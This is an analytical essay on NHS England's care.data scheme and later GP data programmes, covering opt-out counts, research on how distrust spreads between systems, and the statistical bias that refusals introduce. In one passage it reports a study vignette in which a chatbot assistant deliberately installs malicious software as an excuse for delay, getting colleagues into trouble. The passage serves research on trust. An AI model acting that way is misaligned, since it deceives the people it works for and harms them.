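| 2 May 2016 | Type 1: no data to leave the GP practice | 1,461,877 codes, with some patients counted twice | HSCIC |
| October 2016 | Type 2 | 2.2% of over 57 million patients | NHS Digital |
| March 2018 | Type 1 | 2,085,450 | RCGP |

Adding the two types would overstate the total, because many patients probably registered both. The increase in type 1 refusals after 2016 is also uncertain, because HSCIC could not remove duplicates from its count, and the RCGP describes the later figure as a number of people without explaining how NHS Digital calculated it. The type 2 figures are more reliable, and they hardly changed in the months after care.data closed, so its end did not prompt many people to withdraw their refusals.

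The opt-out totals reflect how GP practices handled the scheme as well as patients' opinions. HSJ's *HSCIC publishes fresh data on people opting out of Care.data* quotes medConfidential's Phil Booth, who said practices mostly had refusal rates between 0.5% and 15%. He thought that practices with very high rates had written to their patients or asked them to opt in, and that some with very low rates had told them nothing. Digital Health reported that district rates ranged from 0.2% to more than 13% in Oldham. Patients' concern about privacy is unlikely to have varied sixtyfold between districts, so much of the difference probably came from their doctors.

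Many of these refusals had no effect for a long time. In 2015 HSCIC admitted that it had not acted on about 700,000 type 2 objections, because it lacked the staff and systems to process so many. It began to act on them on 29 April 2016, more than two years after the leaflet. Even then it missed some. In 2018 NHS Digital disclosed that it had never received type 2 objections recorded after March 2015 by practices using one supplier's software. Until these faults became public, patients who had refused had no reason to doubt that HSCIC was respecting their choice.

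### Poor communication or justified objection?

One explanation of care.data's failure is that NHS England explained a sound scheme badly. Caldicott leaned towards this view in October 2015, when she told MPs that the programme's leaders had not done enough work with GPs and the public, and that their explanation of the benefits "was not clear enough", as Digital Health reported. The other explanation is that people understood the scheme well enough and reasonably objected to its purposes and to the organisations that would get the data.

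There is good evidence for the first. Some patients at NHS England's meetings had confused care.data with the Summary Care Record, a separate system that gives key facts from GP records to staff treating patients. Opponents often liked the underlying idea. In 2016 Vezyridis and Timmons interviewed nine people who had opted out or campaigned against the programme, along with seven GPs and 11 researchers. In *Resisting big data exploitations in public healthcare*, they report support for reusing health records for the benefit of society, and one of the nine said they might opt back in. Their earlier paper notes that existing research databases such as QResearch used GP records without provoking similar opposition. This comparison is of limited help to NHS England, because most patients had probably never heard of QResearch, and its use for academic research gave them less to object to.

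People's stated reasons mostly favour the second explanation. Sterckx and colleagues read all 201 comments that the public had left on NHS England's care.data page by June 2015, and checked them against two discussions on the *Guardian*'s website. They found seven concerns:

- lack of transparency
- threats to confidentiality
- the use of an opt-out instead of an opt-in
- damage to trust in GPs and the health service
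- the taking of data that patients regarded as their property
- commercial use
- uses that conflicted with a person's moral values

A better leaflet would have answered the first and part of the third, since many people complained that they could not find a form. It would not have satisfied people who thought the NHS should not supply their records to companies. Later headlines did not create that complaint, since several commenters were already making it in January 2014, before the pause and the story about the actuaries.

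The people in these studies chose to speak up, and Sterckx and colleagues did not count how often each concern appeared. Their work shows what people objected to, but not how common each objection was among the million or more who refused. Vezyridis and Timmons's interviews have the same limit, because they recruited citizens through social media and a patients' newsletter. Several interviewees had opted out to protect the NHS as a public service, fearing that private companies would use the data to weaken it. A poll on privacy might miss that motive. Some interviewees also objected to an all-or-nothing choice that did not let them support medical research while refusing other uses.

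Doctors objected for similar reasons. In July 2014 the BMA's representatives voted that care.data should not continue in its existing form. They cited confidentiality, patients' trust in GPs, the undefined range of future users, the lack of an opt-in and the sale of data for profit, but not the quality of the leaflet. In a survey of more than 400 GPs by the magazine *Pulse* that summer, 31% said they would opt their patients out if NHS England refused to adopt an opt-in, though this would have been unlawful. One Lancashire GP told the magazine that patients were willing at first because they thought the scheme would help emergency doctors, but wanted to withdraw when the practice explained that people outside medicine might see the records and drug companies might use them. If this one doctor's account was typical, clearer communication would have increased refusals.

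The two explanations also overlap, because NHS England could not clearly explain parts of the scheme that were still undecided. When NHS England paused the programme, HSCIC had not finished the code of practice on confidentiality, and officials could not answer many of MPs' questions about how the scheme would work. To be honest with the public in its January 2014 leaflet, NHS England would have had to say that the list of possible customers was still open.

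Poor communication probably explains much of why care.data collapsed so quickly, since its leaflet looked like junk mail and gave even sympathetic patients and doctors a reason to complain. Objections to how the data would be used and who would receive it better explain why Parliament had to change the law and why two years of consultation did not revive the programme. Many of those objections were reasonable, because companies did receive hospital data, the controls were poor, and HSCIC left hundreds of thousands of refusals unprocessed. Some fears were exaggerated, and Partridge was right that insurers could not simply look up a named person's medical record. Nobody knows how many patients would have stayed in a scheme with narrower uses and a personal letter, because NHS England closed care.data before this could be tested in the pathfinder areas.

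## How distrust passes from one programme to the next

When care.data closed in July 2016, more than a million refusals stayed on record. The Care Act still restricted the purposes for which HSCIC could release data, and the doctors and campaigners who had opposed the scheme were still at work. A failed programme can affect its successors through five channels:

- people infer that the next programme will be like the last
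- refusals stay on file
- professionals who control access to records grow more cautious
- laws and public promises narrow what later programmes may do
- campaign groups keep their skills and members

### Five channels

Distrust can spread when people judge a new programme by what they believe about an earlier one. A patient who remembers that the care.data leaflet did not explain who would get the data may expect something to be hidden again when she hears of another plan to copy GP records. She may well be right if the same national body runs both schemes under the same law, because its past conduct is then good evidence of its future conduct. This inference is weaker where the operator, the purpose or the safeguards have changed, but patients often cannot easily find out whether they have.

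A recorded refusal carries over to a new programme whatever the patient thinks of that programme. A patient who objected to care.data in 2014 is still opted out today, even if she has forgotten objecting. This effect weakens only when people withdraw their refusals.

GP partners in England have a practical reason for professional caution, because they are accountable for the data that leave their practice. A partner who had to explain care.data to her patients has reason to ask for more assurance about the next programme, even if she likes it. Doctors' national bodies can act on the same caution, as they did when they objected to Foresight in 2025.

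Laws and promises made in response to distrust bind later programmes even if the distrust has faded. Such laws include the Care Act 2014 and the student privacy laws that American states passed after the collapse of inBloom, a shared database of school pupils' records. A promise can last almost as long as a law, and NHS England still honours the GP opt-out that Jeremy Hunt promised in 2013. These limits don't always harm later programmes, because some patients will object less to a scheme that cannot lawfully give their data to insurers.

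Organised opposition forms sooner after a programme is announced if campaign groups already exist. medConfidential criticised HSCIC's data releases in 2014 and was publishing briefings on opt-outs and AI models in 2026. An experienced group already knows which documents to ask for and which journalists will be interested. A new programme can therefore meet stronger opposition than its predecessor did, even if the public is no more worried.

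The channels also reinforce each other. Campaigners encourage the inference by pointing out what two schemes have in common, and a cautious GP may prompt her patients to refuse. But only inference depends on what people currently think of the new programme, so the earlier programme could still constrain the new one even if a poll showed that trust had recovered.

### Experiments on inference

Researchers have tested the inference channel directly, mostly with AI systems that make mistakes. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 experiments with 3,724 people in the United States. All were preregistered, meaning that the researchers recorded their predictions and methods before collecting the data.

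Study 1a used a real news story about Tammy Dobbs, a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care was cut from 56 hours a week to 32 after the state's algorithm recalculated it. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely another algorithm was to get the same kind of calculation wrong in Kentucky, and the second group rated how likely another person was to do so. The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The difference was modest (d = 0.36). If one reader were drawn at random from each group, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about six times in ten.

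Longoni and colleagues found similar gaps in a nationally representative sample and among people who worked or had trained in technology.

| Study and people | Next algorithm will fail (1–7) | Next person will fail (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1a: disability benefits, 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| 1b: social security, 300 people matched to the US population | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| 1c: benefit fraud checks, 202 people in technology | 5.30 | 4.78 |
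| 2: unemployment benefits, 502 online workers | 5.44 | 4.77 |
| 3: unemployment benefits, no mention of differences | 5.28 | 4.39 |
| 3: the same, after a note stressing differences | 4.64 | 4.45 |
| 5: disability benefits, algorithm decides alone | 5.39 | 4.60 |
| 5: the same, but the next algorithm only assists a person | 4.30 | not applicable |

Their explanation is that people think algorithms are all much the same. In study 2 they asked some participants how similar the algorithms doing this work in different states were, and others how similar the people doing it were. Algorithms scored 5.60 for similarity and people 4.46. In a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect operates through a third factor, perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of the 0.67-point gap in expected failure. The remaining 0.19 was not statistically significant. Participants' scores on a 16-question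 test about AI made no difference. All participants had read that 35% to 40% of such calculations are wrong, so the two groups started with the same information about error rates.

In Study 2, participants predicted the next failure before they rated sameness, so some may have chosen the second answer to fit the first. Study 3 is better evidence because it changed perceived sameness directly. Some participants read that states hire different contractors and that the resulting algorithms have very little in common. This lowered the expected failure of the next algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64, about the same as for a person. Reading this made no difference to ratings of people, presumably because participants already thought people varied.

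In Longoni and colleagues' study 5, the next algorithm either decided alone or made a first calculation and left the final decision to a person. Expected failure was 5.39 when the algorithm decided alone and 4.30 when a person made the final decision. Longoni and colleagues conclude that human oversight stops the failure of one system from counting against another. A simpler reading is that people expect a human to catch mistakes, so they would expect fewer errors from a supervised system even if they had never heard of an earlier failure.

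Studies 6a to 6c tested whether people would still use a public service if they needed it. On a scale where 7 meant most unlikely to apply, people who had read about an algorithm's failure averaged 3.15 for disability benefits, against 2.63 for those who had read about a person's failure. The scores were 3.97 and 2.93 among parents asked about cash assistance for families, and 4.36 and 3.56 for complaints to a consumer protection agency. So a failure in one agency might discourage people from using another. But in each study, the expectation of another failure accounted for only a quarter to a third of the gap. Much of the rest could simply be dislike of dealing with an algorithm.

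None of the main studies can rule that out or measure how far trust fell, because no participants read about an agency where nothing had gone wrong. The ratings show only that people expect more trouble from the next algorithm after an algorithm fails than from the next person after a person fails.

A supplementary study by the same researchers compared an algorithm, a person and a brand that had each miscalculated unemployment benefits. Expected failure was 5.14 for another algorithm, 4.46 for another person and 4.21 for another brand. Because people judge the organisation behind a data programme, the programme has at least as much in common with a brand as with an algorithm. The main result may therefore overstate how readily distrust passes between unrelated organisations. But England's programmes were related, since all of them used NHS records and national NHS bodies ran most of them.

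### How wide the category is

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) did include a comparison group. Participants read about an office assistant, either a chatbot or a human. In one version, the assistant deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and colleagues got into trouble for the delay. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated how likely the assistant, and assistants of the same kind in general, were to do various immoral things.

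In the first study, with 720 people, the bad behaviour raised the rating of chatbot assistants in general from 2.74 to 3.93 out of 7, and of human assistants in general from 2.67 to 3.49. The two increases did not differ significantly. In the second study, with 684 people, the assistant was named Ezal, and the questions were about all AIs or all humans. The rating of AIs in general rose from 2.51 to 3.61, while that of humans in general barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.15.

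The score for Ezal, the AI at fault, went from 2.38 to 5.17. The damage to AIs in general was about two fifths as large, which is still a lot for something another system did.

People blamed human assistants as a group for the conduct of one, but they did not blame humans in general. Manoli and colleagues suggest that distrust spreads when the group seems similar enough to the offender, and that people have much more settled views about humans than about AI. If that is right, distrust should pass easily between two plans to copy GP records, which form a narrow and unfamiliar category, and much less easily from a data plan to the NHS as a whole.

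*Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) broadly supports this finding, with four more experiments in which people generalised from AI errors more than from comparable human errors. Its explanation, unlike Longoni's, is that people seem to think AI is inflexible and can't learn from its mistakes. Both explanations could be true, but they suggest different remedies. An organisation could address Longoni's by showing that its new system is different, and the newer one by showing what it has changed since the last failure.

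In *One Bad Apple*, Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024) had people work through several tasks with help from different algorithms. Poor performance by one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

*Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which a technician working with AI support failed. People then trusted the technician less, but the experiment detected no clear loss of trust in the AI or in the team as a whole. The relevant part had only 219 participants and did not test whether trust fell more for the technician than for the AI, so a small loss of trust in the AI or the team could have gone unnoticed. Still, people seem able to limit their distrust to whoever they think is to blame, at least when they can see who made the mistake. That is harder in a national data programme, where a patient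 may not know which of several bodies released her record.

### How beliefs carry over between tasks

Other researchers measure beliefs as percentages so they can compare them with what perfect reasoning would produce. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 people ten rounds of each of three tasks: spotting grammar mistakes, planning a trip and answering questions about pictures. The simulated AI that helped them was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures, and participants saw the correct answer after every round.

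People's beliefs about the AI's accuracy partly carried over from one task to the next. A belief that was 10 points higher at the end of one task was associated with a starting belief about 3 points higher in the next. The AI's actual accuracy in the earlier task did not help predict that starting belief once the researchers had accounted for what people believed about it. Within a task, people revised their beliefs in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have. People who thought the AI more accurate were also more likely to hand the next decision to it.

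Biswas and colleagues treat the carry-over as an error, because a rational user would reset her beliefs for an unrelated task. This seems too strict, since the participants were dealing with the same AI throughout, and they might reasonably suspect that a system that makes mistakes with grammar will make them elsewhere. The finding about impressions transfers best to data programmes, because people bring their opinion of the last programme to the next one, and that opinion may be kinder or harsher than the programme's record.

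### An illustrative calculation

Some of the distrust that passes from one programme to the next is reasonable. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much might be justified under given assumptions. The figures in this example are hypothetical.

Suppose a patient thinks there is an 80% chance that the operator of a data programme is trustworthy, which is the same as odds of 4 to 1. She thinks that a trustworthy operator has a 4% chance of a scandal in any given year, through bad luck or one careless employee, and that an untrustworthy operator has a 20% chance. Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

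new odds = old odds × (chance of the event if trustworthy ÷ chance if untrustworthy)

If someone is 80% confident that an operator is trustworthy, her odds are 4 to 1. A trustworthy operator has a 4% chance of a scandal in a given year, and an untrustworthy one has a 20% chance. A scandal therefore multiplies her odds by 4 ÷ 20, or 0.2, which lowers them to 0.8 to 1 and her confidence to 44%. A year without a scandal multiplies her odds by 96 ÷ 80, or 1.2.

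| Time | Odds that the operator is trustworthy | Belief |
|---|---|---|
| Before the scandal | 4.00 to 1 | 80% |
| Just after it | 0.80 to 1 | 44% |
| After 1 clean year | 0.96 to 1 | 49% |
| After 3 clean years | 1.38 to 1 | 58% |
| After 6 clean years | 2.39 to 1 | 70% |
| After 9 clean years | 4.13 to 1 | 80% |

Although the patient has no bias against the operator and weighs every piece of evidence correctly, it takes nine good years to restore the trust lost in one bad year. Good years are weak evidence of trustworthiness because even an untrustworthy operator has plenty of them.

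Suppose a new operator takes over, and the patient thinks there is an even chance that it is the same type as the old one, perhaps because it has kept the same managers. If it is a different type, she would judge it afresh, at 80%. Her trust in it is the average of 44% and 80%, which is 62%. That is 18 points lower than if she had simply judged it afresh, and the new operator hasn't done anything yet. If she came to think there was only a one in ten chance that it was the same type, her trust would be 76%. The note in Longoni's third study works by this arithmetic, and only if the patient believes that the two operators differ.

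People who revise their beliefs at half speed, as participants did in the study by Biswas and colleagues, would lose only half as much trust after the scandal. They would also regain it more slowly, taking ten years instead of nine.

The calculation depends heavily on how often misconduct comes to light. The public did not hear at first about the objections that HSCIC had left unprocessed, so some of the years that looked clean were not. A patient who knows this might decide that an untrustworthy operator has only an 8% chance of exposure in a year. A quiet year would then multiply her odds that the operator is trustworthy by only 96 ÷ 92, or about 1.04. Independent audits would help if they were likely to find problems, because a clean audit would then be better evidence than a quiet year.

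### Why trust falls faster than it rises

The American psychologist Paul Slovic made a similar point about nuclear power long before these experiments. In *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy* (1993), he argued that trust is much easier to destroy than to create, which he called the asymmetry principle. Bad events affected the trust people reported much more than good events did. He argued that this is partly because failures are more visible than the routine absence of failure, the news covers them more, and people tend to find bad news more believable. He saw conflicts over risk as a side effect of a democracy in which many people can take part and challenge officials, rather than as a result of public ignorance or irrationality.

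*Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) tested the principle in a survey of 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Bad news again had more effect than good news. But most people in the sample already disliked the technology, and those with clear views for or against it interpreted events to fit those views. Opponents' interpretations may therefore account for much of the apparent asymmetry, though bad news still had more effect among people with no firm opinion. *New Information and Social Trust* (2002), based on two surveys about nuclear power and the food supply, also found that people's reactions to news depended on their existing trust as well as on whether the news was good or bad.

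This matters for the illustrative patient, who gave every year without a scandal its proper weight. A committed opponent might instead take such a year as a sign that the operator had become better at hiding things, and then her trust would never recover. A supporter might dismiss the scandal as one person's mistake. The next event will change the views of undecided patients most. Many people have no settled view of how the NHS uses their data, so a first scandal can turn many of them into opponents. After that, good news about a later programme will do much less to change their minds.

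### The problem of proving cause

The experiments make it plausible that care.data caused the trouble its successors met, but they can't establish it. They measured ratings within minutes of reading a short story, and Manoli and colleagues note that nobody has checked whether the effect they found lasts for weeks or months. The 2021 GP data plan came almost five years after care.data closed. Participants were mostly Americans recruited online, who had nothing at stake and were judging benefit calculations or office software. No experiment described here tested whether the failure of one scheme for sharing medical records makes people refuse another.

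Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, reviewed research on trust and the acceptance of hazards and found that most of it relies on surveys, which provide limited information about causes. If a survey found that people who distrusted care.data also distrust Foresight, the first attitude may have produced the second, or these people may distrust most things that governments do with data. Similarly, in the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people who were more disposed to trust automation had higher expectations of the AI before it had done anything.

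The history is harder still to interpret because each later English programme gave people new reasons to object. Critics of Foresight questioned whether the rules for COVID-19 data covered its purpose, and critics of the Federated Data Platform objected to Palantir's involvement. People could have raised both objections even if care.data had never existed.

The illustrative patient shows how the two sources of distrust become mixed. Suppose the new operator, which she trusts at 62%, has a scandal of its own and her trust falls to 25%. Without the earlier scandal, her trust would have started at 80% and fallen to 44%, so the predecessor's scandal has left the new operator 19 points worse off. But a pollster who interviewed her afterwards would record only the 25%, and she might attribute it entirely to the recent scandal because she remembers it best.

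Comparing successive programmes can also understate how much distrust carries over, because officials who have lived through a failure may design the next programme more carefully, with better letters and narrower purposes. If that programme meets the same resistance as the last one, distrust will seem not to have carried over, even though the better programme might have met little resistance without its predecessor.

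### Data that could separate old distrust from new

The timing of refusals is the most accessible evidence of whether distrust is inherited or new. Inherited distrust should appear as soon as people hear of a programme, before it has done anything wrong, while new distrust should rise after particular mistakes become public. To tell them apart, researchers would need daily or weekly counts of new opt-outs and a record of what people knew and when. A bad announcement complicates the comparison because giving patients too little notice is itself a mistake, so early refusals could reflect either kind of distrust.

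Researchers could also compare people who lived through the earlier failure with people who did not. Care.data applied only to England, so someone who moved there from Scotland after 2016 never received the leaflet, but may have the same GP as a neighbour of the same age who did. If the neighbour is more likely to refuse a new programme, and had not refused before, this would suggest that care.data had a lasting effect. Comparing patients of the same GP matters because practices varied so much in what they told patients. Researchers would still need to account for other differences between people who move and people who stay.

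District records allow a related test, because refusal rates over care.data varied widely between districts. If distrust carries over, districts with high rates should have more new refusals later, counting only patients who had not refused before. This could show that something had persisted locally, but not whether it was the patients' beliefs or their doctors' caution. Asking people on the form why they were refusing would help to tell the two apart.

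A randomised trial would give the clearest answer about inference. When a national body next writes to patients about a data programme, it could randomly send them one of two accurate letters. One would describe only the new programme, while the other would also name the earlier scheme and explain what had changed. Researchers could then count the opt-outs in each group over the following year, which would measure what people did about a real programme. The trial would have to randomise whole GP practices, because neighbours talk and a single household might otherwise receive both letters.

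## Registered refusals after the 2021 GP data plan and what they do to the data

England came closest to testing these ideas on a real programme in 2021, when the government tried for a second time to collect the whole country's GP records. Nobody randomised the letters, and most patients received none. But by then the NHS had a central register of refusals, so officials could count them weekly.

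### The plan and its postponements

The government launched General Practice Data for Planning and Research on 12 May 2021. It would replace about 300 data collections with one, according to NHS Digital's *About the GPDPR programme*. Unlike care.data, the plan required practices' software suppliers to replace patients' identifiers with pseudonyms before the records left the practice. Collection was due to begin on 1 July, and patients had until 23 June, six weeks after the launch, to opt out by giving their practice a type 1 form.

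NHS Digital again relied on GP practices to tell patients. When an MP asked whether the government would write to everyone affected, the Department of Health and Social Care said it had written to practices, which were "best placed to inform patients". Officials clearly expected comparisons with the earlier scheme. By 22 May, NHS Digital's advice to the public, annotated by campaigners in medConfidential's *Collecting GP data* (2021), had a section headed "This is not care.data". In another heading, NHS Digital warned that the data would become less useful if lots of people opted out.

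The timeline in Computer Weekly's *Over a million opt out of NHS data-sharing* shows that security experts, the professional body for IT and a coalition of privacy groups all criticised the plan within four weeks of its launch. On 8 June NHS Digital postponed the start to 1 September. In a joint statement, HDR UK's *NHS Digital GP Dataset*, medical researchers said they hoped people would stay in if they had better information. The doctors' bodies demanded more. In a July letter to NHS Digital, the BMA and RCGP (2021) supported secure sharing for legitimate purposes but listed steps that NHS Digital had to take before collecting any data, starting with its own public information campaign.

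On 19 July the health minister Jo Churchill abandoned the September date. Churchill (2021), in *GP Data for Planning and Research*, a letter to every practice, set no new one and promised that collection would start only when:

- NHS Digital could delete a patient's data if she opted out after it had received them
- practices and NHS Digital had cleared the backlog of opt-outs
- researchers could analyse the data in a secure environment without taking copies away
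- a campaign had made more patients aware of the scheme

Churchill also said that the BMA, the RCGP and the National Data Guardian would have to be satisfied with the arrangements. The government had been planning to abolish the type 1 opt-out, and she put this off for at least a year. The promise to delete data covered only the new collection, not the COVID-19 one.

The plan never restarted. In June 2024 NHS Digital's website still described a redesign "from the ground up" with no start date, and the legal documents were still withdrawn. HSJ's *All General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR) articles* lists a report that the programme had lost 75% of its budget partway through a year. NHS England's *Retire GP Data for Planning and Research Standard* (2025) records that the technical standard telling software suppliers how to send the data was withdrawn on 30 October 2025. Yet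 NHS Digital's web page *General Practice Data for Planning and Research (GPDPR)*, last edited in February 2026, still describes the collection as under development. In March 2026 a minister's answer to Parliament, *General Practitioners* (Ahmed, 2026), proposed moving decisions about secondary use to national and regional bodies, by changing the law if necessary. This could reduce the control that had let practices delay the 2021 plan.

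### Counting the refusals

NHS Digital's *National Data Opt-out, May 2021* (2021) recorded 1,650,355 national opt-outs on 1 May 2021. The patients' group use MY data, citing the official statistics, reported 3,032,917 by 1 July, or 4.97% of registered patients. Computer Weekly reported increases of 107,249 in May and 1,275,153 in June, when the mainstream media took up the story.

NHS Digital had not collected any data under the plan, so these people could not have been reacting to misuse of that data. They refused soon after hearing of the plan, as we would expect if they had inherited distrust from earlier programmes. But the short deadline and the missing letter were new mistakes that may also have led people to refuse, and the counts don't show how much each cause contributed. In late July about half of adults in England, some 20 million people, were still unaware of the plan and so had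 no chance to react to it.

*Questions of trust?* (Hutchings, 2023), an article for the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, gives the rate of registered refusals for October 2023. The most recent figure is in *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker* (2026), a regular survey by Understanding Patient Data, an organisation that explains how health data is used.

| Date | National opt-outs | Share of registered patients | Source |
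|---|---|---|---|
| 1 July 2018 | 1,602,910 | 2.71% | use MY data |
| 7 March 2019 | 1,639,012 | 2.74% | use MY data |
| 1 May 2021 | 1,650,355 | about 2.7% | NHS Digital |
| 1 July 2021 | 3,032,917 | 4.97% | use MY data |
| 1 November 2021 | not given | 5.39% | Tazare and colleagues |
| October 2023 | just over 3.3 million | 5.4% | Hutchings |
| November 2024 | 3,619,104, probably including people who have died | 5.40% | NHS England |
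| 31 May 2026 | not given | 5.62% | Understanding Patient Data |

The series is a running total, so it does not show reversals separately. A month with 10,000 new refusals and 9,000 reversals would look the same as a month with 1,000 new refusals and no reversals. Even so, if a tenth of the people who refused in June 2021 had later opted back in, the national rate would have dropped by about 0.2 points unless other people had replaced them. Instead it stayed at about 5.4% for three years and then rose slightly. The postponement, Churchill's conditions and the plan's quiet disappearance did not bring many people back. Some may still object, and others have probably forgotten that they refused.

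In August 2026 the health innovation minister, James Frith, wrote to MPs that the 2021 plan had pushed the national opt-out rate from "below 1%" to above 5%, according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. The published statistics show a rate of about 2.8% at the end of May 2021 and 2.71% as early as July 2018. The error blames the 2021 plan for refusals that mostly date from care.data. Frith also reported about 60,000 new opt-outs in four months, which he attributed to increased media interest rather than to anything the Federated Data Platform had done. That is roughly 0.1% of patients, compared with more than 2% in June 2021 alone.

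The figures for type 1 opt-outs, the kind that would have kept records out of the 2021 collection, are much less reliable. medConfidential's *Opt out rates over time* (2026) estimates that the rate rose by about a quarter in 2021, from 2.59% to 3.3%, and blames NHS England for advertising only the national opt-out. But the 2.59% dates from 2016, and the RCGP's count for March 2018 was already slightly higher than the one medConfidential gives for March 2025. The increase in 2021 may therefore have been much smaller than a quarter, or later withdrawals of opt-outs may have hidden it. Ahmed (2026) told Parliament in *Medical Records* that the government has no central record of type 1 opt-outs, so ministers cannot settle the matter.

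Ahmed's answer also shows that these refusals affect research unrelated to the plan. The Clinical Practice Research Datalink (CPRD), a database run by the medicines regulator, receives de-identified records from about a third of English practices. It receives no new data about patients who register either kind of opt-out. Later drug safety studies that use CPRD therefore lack new data about patients who refused the 2021 plan, even though the plan never collected any data.

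### Who refused

Tazare and colleagues studied the increase using NHS Digital's public counts of national opt-outs, broken down by age, sex, district and GP practice. They compared the counts at the end of May 2021 with those at the end of June, and matched each practice's postcode to an official index of deprivation. They had no individual records, because an opt-out is meant to keep those from researchers.

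| Group | End of May 2021 | End of June 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 2.77% | 4.97% |
| Women and girls | 3.02% | 5.53% |
| Men and boys | 2.51% | 4.41% |
| Aged 0–9 | 1.25% | 1.38% |
| Aged 30–39 | 3.15% | 6.37% |
| Aged 40–49 | 2.89% | 6.04% |
| Aged 70–79 | 4.04% | 5.48% |
| Aged 90 and over | 2.53% | 2.77% |

In May the highest refusal rate was among people in their seventies. By the end of June people in their thirties had overtaken them, and the rate among people in their forties had more than doubled. The people who refused over this plan were thus generally younger than those who had refused before it.

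District opt-out rates at the end of June ranged from 2.31% in Doncaster to 11.35% in Oldham. Much of this variation predated the 2021 plan. Oldham had also been at the top after care.data, and in March 2019, 1% of practices accounted for 16% of all national opt-outs, according to use MY data. Tazare and colleagues cite an analysis of 2017 data suggesting that a few practices had opted patients out by default. medConfidential doubts this, because the NHS wrote to everyone with a converted opt-out in 2018 and the total kept rising. This is weak evidence against default opt-outs, since patients whose practice had opted them out without asking might well have ignored the letter.

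If distrust persisted locally, districts with many refusals after care.data should have had more new ones in 2021. Tazare and colleagues found that the increase tended to be smaller where rates were already highest. This seems to be evidence against persistent distrust, but they measured the increase as a percentage of the existing rate, which makes it look larger in districts that started low. A rise from 1% to 3% is a 200% increase, while a rise from 8% to 11% is only a 38% increase, even though it adds more refusals per head. Comparing new refusals per head would be fairer, and the published counts are enough to do it.

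Studies differ on whether refusal rates vary with deprivation. Tazare and colleagues saw no clear trend across practices, whereas Hutchings found that rates in July 2023 were about a third higher in the least deprived areas than in the most deprived. Both may be right, because practices vary so much that a modest gradient is hard to see when each is plotted separately, and easier to see in averages for large groups. The pattern could also have changed in the two years between the two sets of data.

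### The error in an average

Losing records at random does little harm. Tazare and colleagues imagined a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting a rise in a rare cancer from 1 to 1.22 cases per 100,000 people a year. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of the adults opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did.

The more serious problem is that people who refuse may differ from people who stay. Suppose researchers want to know what share of the population has some condition. The true share is a mixture of the two groups:

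true mean = (1 − share refusing) × mean of stayers + share refusing × mean of leavers

The researchers see only the stayers. Subtracting the true mean from the stayers' mean gives the error:

error = share refusing × (mean of stayers − mean of leavers)

Suppose 5% of patients refuse to share their data, and a condition affects 16% of them and 10% of the other patients. The prevalence calculated from the remaining data is 10%, but the true prevalence is 10.3%, an error of 0.05 × (10 − 16), or −0.3 percentage points.

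An error of 0.3 points is trivial for many purposes but large for a dataset of this size. If England has 57 million patients and 5% refuse, about 54 million records remain. The usual formula for sampling error would give a 95% margin of about 0.008 points either side of 10%, so the researchers would be extremely confident in a range that excludes the true share of 10.3%. A random sample of n people has a typical error of √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n), where p is the true share. Setting this equal to 0.003, with p at 0.103, gives n of about 10,300, so for this one question the 54 million self-selected records are no more accurate than a random sample of that size.

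The error is larger where more people refuse. If 25% of people in an area refuse, and they differ from those who don't by the same amount, the data still show 10% but the true figure is 11.5%. That 1.5-point error is about as large as the typical error in a random sample of 450 people.

Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, published a general version of this result in 2018. His identity is exact for any population and any way of losing records:

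error = correlation × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × standard deviation

f is the share of the population in the data, the correlation is between being in the data and having the condition, and the standard deviation measures how much people vary in whether they have the condition. In the example, f is 0.95, so the square root is 0.229, the standard deviation is 0.304 and the correlation is −0.043. Their product is −0.003, the same 0.3 points as before.

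Meng's version shows how much even a weak link between refusing and illness can matter. A correlation of −0.043, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible, reduces 54 million records to the equivalent of a random sample of 10,300. Population size does not appear in the identity, so a country twice as large with the same refusal rate and correlation would have twice as many records and the same error.

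Refusals can also distort a link between two conditions. Tazare and colleagues simulated 10 million people, of whom 10% had anxiety and 1% a rare cancer, with no connection between the two. When only one of the conditions affected refusal, the results stayed correct but became less precise. When both did, a false connection could appear. Its size depends on how the two combine, because refusals multiply the odds ratio, the usual measure of such a link, by:

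(share staying with both × share staying with neither) ÷ (share staying with anxiety only × share staying with cancer only)

Suppose 5% of healthy people refuse, 10% of those with anxiety only and 15% of those with cancer only. If 20% of people with both refuse, the refusals multiply the odds ratio between anxiety and cancer by 0.99, a change too small to notice. If 40% of them refuse, the factor is 0.75, and anxiety appears to protect people against cancer even if the two are unrelated.

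### When weighting can help

Survey researchers often correct for missing people by giving more weight to respondents who resemble those people. This works when the researchers know which characteristics explain how the missing people differ from the respondents.

The difference between the 10% and 16% in the example might be entirely due to age. Suppose the condition affects 5% of people under 50 and 20% of people over 50, whether or not they refuse, and that a third of the people who stay in the data are over 50, compared with 73% of those who refuse. GP registration lists show that about 35% of the whole population is over 50, so the researchers can count each older person in the data slightly more and each younger one slightly less. The weighted result is 10.3%, which matches the rate in the whole population.

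People who opt out may be sicker than people of the same age who stay, perhaps because a sensitive diagnosis made them worry about who would see it. If so, weighting by age won't correct the error, because it uses healthier people to represent them. NHS England publishes refusal rates by age, sex and practice, but not by diagnosis or ethnicity. Tazare and colleagues conclude that researchers probably cannot recover unbiased results, because nobody has the data on refusers needed to correct the bias.

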